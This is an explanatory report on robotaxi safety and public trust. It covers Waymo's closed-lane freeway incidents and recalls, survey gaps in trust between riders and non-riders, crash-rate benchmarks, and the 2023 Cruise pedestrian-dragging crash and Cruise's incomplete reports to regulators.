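According to SFist (2026), a second video from Slade shows that someone at Waymo had taken over the car remotely before the trouble began. That contact could instead have been ordinary remote assistance, in which people elsewhere respond to a robotaxi's requests for guidance. Waymo didn't state in its recall report whether anyone was helping the car at the time.

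The couple heard from a representative only after the car had stopped. She said it looked like a stressful experience and asked what they wanted to do next, including whether to continue the journey. They got out, and Slade took an Uber home. Waymo later offered them three free rides worth up to $40 each. Press accounts of these contacts include no explanation for what the car had done. The representative may not have known of one, since Waymo's safety committee didn't meet about the incidents until the next day.

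Slade was frightened, and his figures for speed and time are estimates. But he filmed part of the ride, and federal filings confirm that seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area that day.

### The causes Waymo gave and the June fix

Those filings exist because US companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and correct them, a process known as a recall. For a robotaxi, the correction can be a software update. Waymo gives its account of the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

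The first six incidents happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

In the Bay Area on May 18, seven Waymo robotaxis drove between the cones separating a closed lane from the one beside it. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In a public statement that cited no particular incident, the company said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software".

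The "and/or" matters to anyone deciding when to trust the car. If the software detected the cones but treated a merging truck as the greater danger, the risk is highest in crowded merges. If it didn't recognise the closure, the car could drive into a closed lane even on an empty road. Slade's description of cars merging from all over the place suggests the first explanation, but the acceleration suggests the second, since a car that had detected roadworks would presumably slow down. However, the fix included slowing cars when they detect a possible construction zone, so the old software may not have done this even when it recognised one. The seven cars may also have gone wrong for different reasons.

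Waymo decided on a recall on June 8. The report that NHTSA received on June 17 described the planned software improvements only in general terms. In the amended version of July 2, Waymo specified that the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also let remote staff do more if a car entered such a zone. It began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

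### The same failure in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymos were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

The last three were probably the cars that entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates those entries to November 5, but November 9 fits the evidence better. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, places them in the previous week. Rivers also puts them one day before an incident on Interstate 280, which *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) dates to Tuesday, November 10.

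On Interstate 280, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covered Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It became public on November 17. By then, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

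Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for the intersection problem on November 6.

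News reports give different vehicle counts for these recalls, partly because Waymo had filed other recalls in the preceding year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that drove on before a stopped school bus had turned off its warning lights, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads.

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
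| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Manual traffic control | 4,488 |

The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Each of the November recalls apparently covered the whole driverless fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report that gave a figure of 3,871 cars for November, probably carried over from June.

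### Trust after a fix that did not hold

The known incidents were about as frequent after the fix as before it. There were 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's fleet had grown and its freeway service had reached Austin. If the cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn, that rate fell by more than 70%. Waymo's filing also refers to "other events" in the spring that it doesn't count. Without the mileage and a full list of incidents, an outsider can't tell how much the software improved.

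The June account may also have been true but incomplete. Perhaps the update dealt with the causes Waymo had found, and the cars entered closed lanes in the autumn for a different reason. An engineer would recognize this as a new fault, but to a passenger or a road worker it would look like the old one. The passenger is left to wonder what else the account omits, much as Dennis Tajer asked what else was missing from the 737 MAX manual.

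Each failed fix can sharply reduce a rider's confidence in the next one. Suppose a rider thinks there is an 80% chance that a company tests its fixes well. If it does, each fix works 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, each works half the time. The rider should give the first announced fix an 82% chance of working. If it fails, the chance for the second drops to 68%, and if that fails too, the chance for the third drops to 56%, only slightly better than even, however sensible the company's technical explanation sounds.

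Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who has long studied automated vehicle safety, raised this problem in June, before the autumn incidents. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that Waymo had three times kept driving after a quick fix, only for more failures to follow. His three cases were the flooded roads, the school buses and the April response to the Phoenix closures. He asked what had changed to make the next quick fix more believable.

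Koopman is a little harsh on Waymo in his third example. The April measures responded to cars that drove past ramp signs in Phoenix, while the May cars drove between cones in another state, and the filing lists no later cases in Phoenix. He also chose cases in which a fix had failed. Waymo may have made many other fixes that worked and never reached the news, and a rider who knew about those should lose less confidence than in the calculation above.

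The autumn incidents nevertheless support his main concern. The June recall put new software in every affected car, and the DMV stressed that the November entries came after those corrective actions. In mid-November, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

Slade lost trust well before any of this. He had often used Waymos in the city, and he wrote in his first posts that they weren't ready for highways. A month later he told Johns he had ridden in one only once since and didn't want to use the service again. Waymo had not yet returned to freeways, so that ride must have been on city streets, where this fault did not apply.

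His distrust had therefore spread beyond the conditions in which he saw the car fail. This may not be just poor calibration, because he was objecting to more than the failure rate. Tangermann reports in *Waymo Pulled Its Cars From the Freeway After One Fled Police* that he never wanted to repeat the feeling of having lost his autonomy in the car. Better recognition of cones makes such a moment less likely, but it doesn't give the passenger anything more to do when it happens. The expanded remote assistance might help if somebody answers within 20 seconds.

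### "No collisions" and "imminent hazard"

Waymo says its cars are safe overall and that it deals with problems responsibly. It says its cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. It also stressed that the closed-lane incidents had led to no collisions or injuries.

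In May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 spring entries would amount to about one failure in 29,000 encounters. But the daily count presumably includes roadworks on ordinary streets, so this failure rate is a poor guide to how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, where speeds are higher.

None of the 11 entries into closed lanes ended in a collision, which is good news but weak evidence that such collisions are rare. If 24% of such entries ended in a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about one time in twenty. There are also too few incidents to estimate how bad a collision with a road crew would be.

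The DMV based its judgment on the danger rather than the outcomes so far. It said Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). In June, by contrast, Waymo had returned to freeways eight days after filing a recall report that described no finished remedy. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company still plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car. A person could then intervene again if the software drove toward a road crew.

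Both positions can be right. A fleet may crash less often than human drivers over all its miles and still be unusually dangerous to the few people who work behind cones. These workers are third parties who depend on drivers to understand that a row of cones means a closed lane, and they can't tell whether an approaching Waymo has recognized the closure. Police officers have a little more power, but the one on Interstate 280 had to use a patrol car as a barrier to exercise it.

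The recall process does little to inform either group. Manufacturers normally have to notify the owners of recalled vehicles, but Waymo owned every car in the June recall, so it reported that no notices were necessary. A road worker would have had to read the news or look up the filing to learn about the recall. In the July version of the filing, they would have read that every driverless car had received the new software.

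## Surveys of riders and non-riders in cities with robotaxis

In surveys from 2026, people who had ridden in driverless cars trusted them far more than people who had only encountered them on the street. A commuter who rides in a Waymo every day has very different evidence about the cars than a road worker who knows them from news about closed lanes. It is harder to tell whether riding builds trust or trusting people are more likely to ride, and which group judges the cars' safety more accurately.

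### Trust among Bay Area residents

For *Trust in the wild* (2026), Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered automated vehicles in real life. Of these, 376 had ridden in robotaxis. The other 435 were third parties who had encountered them as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers of their own vehicles.

82% of passengers trusted the vehicles to be safe, compared with 43% to 45% of the other groups. A British trial, run partly on the road and partly in a simulator, also found no significant difference in trust between cyclists, pedestrians and drivers. Trust seems to differ mainly between people who have ridden in a robotaxi and everyone else.

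Passengers also worried less about malfunctions (45%, against 63% of pedestrians and cyclists). But if 82% of passengers trusted the cars, at least 27% both trusted them and worried about malfunctions, so many people can evidently trust a car without believing that it never fails.

Of the sample, 61% trusted the vehicles, which Guirado and colleagues compare with a national figure of 13%. The 61% is a poor estimate of trust in the Bay Area as a whole, because passengers made up 46% of the sample. If only a fifth of residents had ridden, and trust within each group were the same as in the survey, the figure would be about 52%.

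The 13% is also low compared with other national results. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 22% of US adults said they would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount. Trust among the Bay Area's non-passengers is about twice that 22%, whereas it is more than three times the 13%.

Guirado and colleagues think that living among robotaxis may raise trust. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll by the advocacy group GrowSF, found that strong opposition in San Francisco had fallen from 35% to 16% by July 2025. But Guirado and colleagues note that Bay Area residents may be the kind of people who would have trusted the technology anyway.

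Survey results from Los Angeles give the idea less support. Waymo operates there too, but the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* found that only 9% of 1,280 county residents considered automated vehicles safe from accidents. The question seems to have set a strict standard for safety, since only 12% said the same of Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers, which is not a significant difference, and only 27% said it of private vehicles.

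### Inside the car and in front of it

Passengers might trust robotaxis more because being inside one feels safer than standing in front of one. If so, the same person should answer differently when asked to imagine each position. Two national surveys tested this. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* covers 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,112 adult citizens surveyed in early May, with a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points.

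| Position | Comfortable with driverless cars (Batur and Pendyala) | Would feel safe with driverless cars (YouGov) | Would feel safe without them (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 24.7% | 29% | 81% |
| Pedestrian | 22.0% | 27% | 65% |
| Driver of another car | 24.5% | 31% | 69% |

(Batur and Pendyala's pedestrian question also covered cycling, and their passenger question was about riding alone.)

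People gave nearly the same answers for all three positions, so position probably does not explain a gap of almost 40 points in the Bay Area. Most respondents had to imagine these situations, though, since only 4% of YouGov's sample and 7% of Batur and Pendyala's had ridden in a driverless car.

The last column shows that the share of people who would feel safe was lower with driverless cars than with human driving, by 52 points for passengers and by 38 points for pedestrians and drivers. If people feared driverless cars more when they had not chosen the risk, we would expect the larger drop among pedestrians. The questions were not quite parallel, because YouGov asked passengers about a car driven by a person and asked the others about a city without driverless cars.

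Riders are also more comfortable than non-riders when they are outside the car. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were roughly three times as likely as others to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, and about three times as likely to say they would rather cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. A pedestrian who acts on that preference is relying on the car, which may be a mistake if it belongs to a different company from the one they rode with.

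Three-quarters of respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and as many thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riders and non-riders gave similar answers on both points. This interest in control fits the Delft experiment, in which participants liked having buttons even though they seldom needed them.

### Does riding build trust, or do trusting people ride?

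Some of the difference must come from who chooses to ride. In a YouGov poll, 32% of people said they would probably or definitely want to try a driverless car, and 55% said they probably or definitely would not. New passengers will come mainly from the first group.

Riders also differ from non-riders in education and age. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for people aged 65 and over. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

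Selection alone could produce a gap like the one in the Bay Area. Suppose that half of 1,000 residents trust robotaxis and that riding never changes anyone's mind. If 40% of the residents who trust robotaxis and 10% of the others have ridden in one, then 200 of the 250 riders (80%) trust them, compared with 300 of the 750 non-riders (40%).

Learning from rides alone could also produce the gap, but the effect would have to be very strong. If future passengers started out with the same trust as non-passengers, about 44%, riding would have to persuade about two-thirds of those who didn't trust robotaxis, without losing the trust of anyone who did, to raise the figure to 82%.

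Other surveys show similar gaps. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders said they would be comfortable riding alone. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders told the Pew Research Center they would be extremely or very comfortable. These larger samples make it clearer that the gap exists, but they don't explain it, because each survey questioned people only once.

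Guirado and colleagues find weak evidence that passengers learn from riding. Passengers were less worried about malfunctions than pedestrians and cyclists were, but about 55% of each group worried about unpredictable human behavior. Learning would explain this pattern, because a ride gives a person evidence about the car's software but hardly any about how other people behave. If passengers were just more relaxed people, they should have worried less about both risks.

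But selection could also explain this pattern. People who fear malfunctions have a good reason to avoid robotaxis, but those who fear reckless human drivers have no particular reason to and may even prefer robotaxis. The pattern is therefore evidence against riders being less anxious in general, but it is consistent with their having trusted the technology before they rode.

J.D. Power conducted an older survey of 408 people in San Francisco and Phoenix while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was still running. Nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders did not believe that automated vehicles were safer than humans, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Taxi Concerns Revealed by JD Power Survey*. Perhaps riders believe, either from riding or beforehand, that a robotaxi is safe enough to use but not that it drives better than a person.

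A company could test this by offering free rides to a randomly chosen half of the people on a waiting list and surveying everyone on the list some months later. The two halves would have started out equally trusting on average, so a later difference in trust would have to come from the offer. The test wouldn't show how riding affects people who would never join the list, who probably trust the cars least.

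The closest evidence is the Guangzhou study described earlier, in which average trust rose after one smooth ride. This suggests that people learn something from riding, although the study had no comparison group.

### What a rider and a resident learn from the same cars

Two equally open-minded people can reach very different conclusions if only one of them rides in robotaxis. Suppose a robotaxi fails noticeably on one trip in 1,000. The rider and the non-rider both start out expecting one failure in ten trips, about as firmly as if they had watched ten trips and seen one failure. Each then updates the estimate by adding new failures to the one and new observations to the ten.

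The rider and the resident both start with an estimate of one failure in 10 trips. The rider then takes 200 trips without a problem, which lowers the rider's estimate to one failure in 210 trips, or about 0.5%. The resident sees 20 robotaxis pass without a problem and hears about five failures, which raises the resident's estimate to six failures in 35 observations, or about 17%. The table shows how these estimates change with the evidence.

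| Observer | New evidence | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | 200 uneventful trips | 0.5% |
| Rider who follows the news | 200 uneventful trips and five reported failures | 2.8% |
| Resident | 20 uneventful passes and five reported failures | 17% |
| Resident who ignores the news | 20 uneventful passes | 3.3% |
| Resident who knows how many trips lie behind the news | 20 uneventful passes and five failures in 5,000 trips | 0.12% |

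The rider expects about five times too many failures and the first resident about 170 times too many, so in this example the more trusting person is also better calibrated. The resident's error comes from counting the five reported failures but not the thousands of uneventful trips that nobody reported. Learning about those trips would improve the resident's estimate more than 200 rides improved the rider's.

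Two hundred trips is a lot, which favors riding in this comparison. After only five trips without a problem, the rider's estimate would still be 6.7%, twice that of the resident who ignores the news. But a passenger watches the car for a whole trip and a pedestrian for a few seconds, so one trip should probably count for more than seeing the car pass once.

Riding can also give people the wrong idea of how safe the cars are for others. A passenger may have 200 comfortable trips without noticing how close the car came to a cyclist. The calculation also depends on the cars being better than both people first thought. If robotaxis failed on one trip in five, regular riders would be the first to lose trust.

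The news can also mislead residents by mixing up different systems. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities who regularly encountered driverless cars. Worries about the cars' safety were linked to stories of fatal crashes, particularly ones involving Tesla's partially automated system, which a human driver must supervise. If three of the resident's five failures had involved such a system, leaving them out would cut the estimate from 17% to 9%.

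Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people, who most often responded to driverless cars by being more careful, letting them pass, or waving and staring at them. Others took advantage of the cars' caution by cutting them off or recklessly crossing in front of them. Some of these people trusted the cars a great deal, but a person who steps in front of a robotaxi to test whether it will stop could be killed if it doesn't. The researchers recruited nine of the 52 through a Reddit forum about self-driving cars and its members' contacts, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Interviews like these can show what kinds of reactions exist, but not how common they are among residents.

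### What happens when pedestrians get the experience

People can gain trust in robotaxis without riding in one. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people in China spent 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road without traffic lights. Commercial robotaxis drove through at random, and a Pony.ai car kept passing with a safety driver who never had to intervene. Participants trusted automated vehicles significantly more afterwards.

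This study is better evidence of learning than a survey, because the participants did not choose how much contact they had. It also concerns pedestrians, for whom selection matters most, since those in a city with robotaxis meet the cars whether they trust them or not. But Chang and colleagues had no comparison group, and they told participants to cross as often as possible. The cars also always behaved safely, so the study cannot show whether trust would have fallen if the cars had behaved unsafely.

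Participants who reported more careless crossing and less yielding to traffic trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people came to trust the robotaxis because the cars responded safely to their mistakes. Their statistical model doesn't support this well, because the association was the same before the 20 minutes as afterwards. Careless pedestrians may simply trust traffic more in general.

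People's existing attitudes also affect how they interpret ordinary encounters. In *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2023) showed 1,133 residents of British Columbia eight video clips of cars and pedestrians meeting at crosswalks. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers told each participant that a random half of them were self-driving. Participants rated how safe and comfortable each encounter seemed for the pedestrian.

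Because the labels were random, differences in how the cars drove could not explain a consistent difference in the ratings. Gill and colleagues estimated that 41% of people were biased against cars with the self-driving label, 34% were biased in their favor, and 25% had little or no bias. The average bias was slightly negative. People who felt anxious about self-driving technology were more likely to rate it harshly, while most demographic factors and travel habits made no clear difference.

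Gill and colleagues expressed the bias as extra passing time, the gap in seconds between the pedestrian and the car. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than human drivers do to make up for the bias of 85% of the population. The extra time would make pedestrians more comfortable, but the figure is not an estimate of how much time they need to be safe.

The experiment suggests that riders and residents may differ in how they interpret evidence, as well as in how much they collect. If distrust makes the resident who ignores the news mistake two of 20 uneventful passes for near misses, that resident's estimate stays at 10%, even though the cars did nothing wrong. A rider who trusts the car could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real near miss. Their estimates would then converge much more slowly with experience than in the calculation.

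### Waymo's crash record as a benchmark

How safe the cars are determines whether 82% is too much trust or 44% is too little. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

Teoh and colleagues first had to make the crash records of robotaxis and human drivers comparable. Until mid-2025, robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

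By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Judging crashes from short written accounts is subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

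Waymo had too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to allow much of a comparison with human drivers. It had one crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected for human drivers over the same distance, and three with cyclists, compared with two or three expected. Its true rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.7 times that of human drivers.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and nine injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

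The expected numbers depend heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the San Francisco area is only 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes and adjusts it for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's adjustments are sensible, but most people who read "82% fewer" won't know how much that figure depends on them.

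At Teoh and colleagues' unadjusted rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over Waymo's 271 million miles. This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, whose cars spend more of their time on busy streets. Even so, Waymo had far fewer pedestrian crashes (seven) and fewer cyclist crashes (nine). If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would still have nine or fewer cyclist crashes by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that Waymo is safer is therefore strong for pedestrians and somewhat weaker for cyclists.

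The advantage is also smaller for people behind a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, a borderline result that could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

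Other drivers were to blame for most of the 78 crashes, and Waymo's mistakes mainly involved stopping in the wrong place. In two of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo car may have braked for something that wasn't there. In one of these, the car started to move, stopped again and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why in its crash report. The driver behind was in a similar position to the cyclist in the invented case at the start.

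Some harm to third parties doesn't appear in the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error took a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, so this one wouldn't count. The same rule applies to human drivers, so the comparison is fair but incomplete. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* adds that crash figures also leave out the danger from Waymos that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles.

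### Whose trust is closer to the record

On city streets, passengers' trust seems to fit Waymo's safety record better than the general public's views do. In YouGov's poll, 61% of people thought a car with an average human driver was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% thought a driverless car was. Waymo's crash data strongly suggest that its driverless cars are safer.

However, YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, not just Waymo's. Waymo's competitors don't have to publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. So a pedestrian who distrusts an unfamiliar robotaxi from another company isn't contradicting any evidence.

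People may also know the cars' crash record and still not call them safe. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Someone who expects robotaxis to match a sober, attentive driver could accept all of Waymo's numbers and still be among the non-passengers who don't trust its cars.

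A general question about trust also can't show whether people trust the cars more where they drive well and less where they drive badly. Both crash comparisons use human crash rates that exclude freeways, so they provide no benchmark for freeways, where Waymos entered closed lanes. A passenger who is equally relaxed on a city street and at a freeway construction zone has good evidence for relaxing only on the city street. The Pew, USC, YouGov, and Batur and Pendyala surveys had all ended by May 10, 2026, eight days before Elliot Slade's ride on Highway 101, so they can't show how the Bay Area incidents or the failed fix affected the trust of riders or non-riders.

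## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the account regulators did not get

Until October 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), were the two companies running robotaxis in San Francisco. That month California suspended Cruise's permit, three weeks after one of its cars ran over a woman and dragged her along the street. Regulators objected to the car's behavior and to what Cruise had left out of its account of the crash.

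Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024, along with a partly redacted technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

### The first impact

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left set off from a green light at Fifth and Market streets. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

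Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But it calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed. The software sent the braking command about half a second too late. That calculation fits poorly with the annex's summary, which suggests that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds before she landed.

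Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's software predicted paths for the two that would lead to a collision, but it considered only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. The Cruise car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

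### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car braked because it detected something in its lane, though by then it was recognizing the woman as a person only intermittently. After the impact, the software had to choose between staying put and pulling over. According to Exponent, it went wrong in these steps:

1. The software registered a collision and checked where the object had been just beforehand, to work out which part of the car had struck it.
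2. The car's own body blocked most of the view from its lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. They could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe and chose to pull over out of traffic.
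4. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped again because her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated the mismatched wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

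Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known that they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A person who does not know where the pedestrian has gone has a strong reason to stay still. In the sequence Exponent describes, the software classified the collision as a "side impact" and never revised that classification in later steps, although a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

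Even a side impact should have been reason enough for the car to wait. The software was designed to treat anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so the car should have allowed for having just struck someone who was now right beside it. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote assistance, which connected within five seconds of the impact. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Even after a scrape with a parked van, when clearing the lane makes sense, waiting a few seconds would do little harm.

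### What Cruise knew and what it passed on

Some people working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging almost immediately. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one remote assistance worker saw the woman land on the hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached Cruise's managers that night. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director, Matt Wood, wrote in an emergency chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

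| Audience | Video | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that stopped at the impact | No. It said the car had stopped immediately |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | The dragging did not play on October 3; full copy sent that afternoon | Not in the meeting or in its first two written reports |
| California DMV | Disputed for October 3; full copy sent October 13 | Not on October 3 |
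| San Francisco police, fire and transport agencies | Full video on October 3 | Yes, when officials asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Full copy sent October 19 | Not in a call on October 3 or its written answers of October 19 |

Cruise had a fair complaint about the early news coverage, because the fire department had announced that a woman was pinned under an autonomous vehicle without mentioning the Nissan. Just after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that its car had stopped immediately after hitting her, which they believed at the time. Senior managers discussed a correction later that morning and decided against one, partly to avoid another round of headlines. Staff were still giving reporters the original statement that afternoon. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician.

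Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA show that a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". But Wood's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody told the regulators what they had missed. When city officials saw the whole video that afternoon, they asked about the second movement and Cruise confirmed it.

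Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. It did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its best evidence against such an intent was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But the firm didn't interview any regulators, and some employees had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

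In November 2024, Cruise went further than its investigators had and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission concerns a written report rather than the video meetings, and companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial. Still, it makes the innocent explanation of that report harder to accept.

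In a condensed version of Quinn Emanuel's findings, Luu comments that Cruise's behavior is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, that is a reason to worry about technology companies running cars, because pedestrians can't opt out of robotaxis the way people can delete an app if they dislike how its maker handles faults.

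### The penalties and the end of the service

- **October 24, 2023:** The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It gave two grounds: the car's behavior, and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement.
- **November 2, 2023:** Cruise, which had already paused driverless service in every city, recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision.
- **December 14, 2023:** Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and the chief executive had resigned.
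- **2024:** The Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*.
- **September 30, 2024:** NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- **November 2024:** Cruise agreed to the $500,000 criminal fine that went with its admission.

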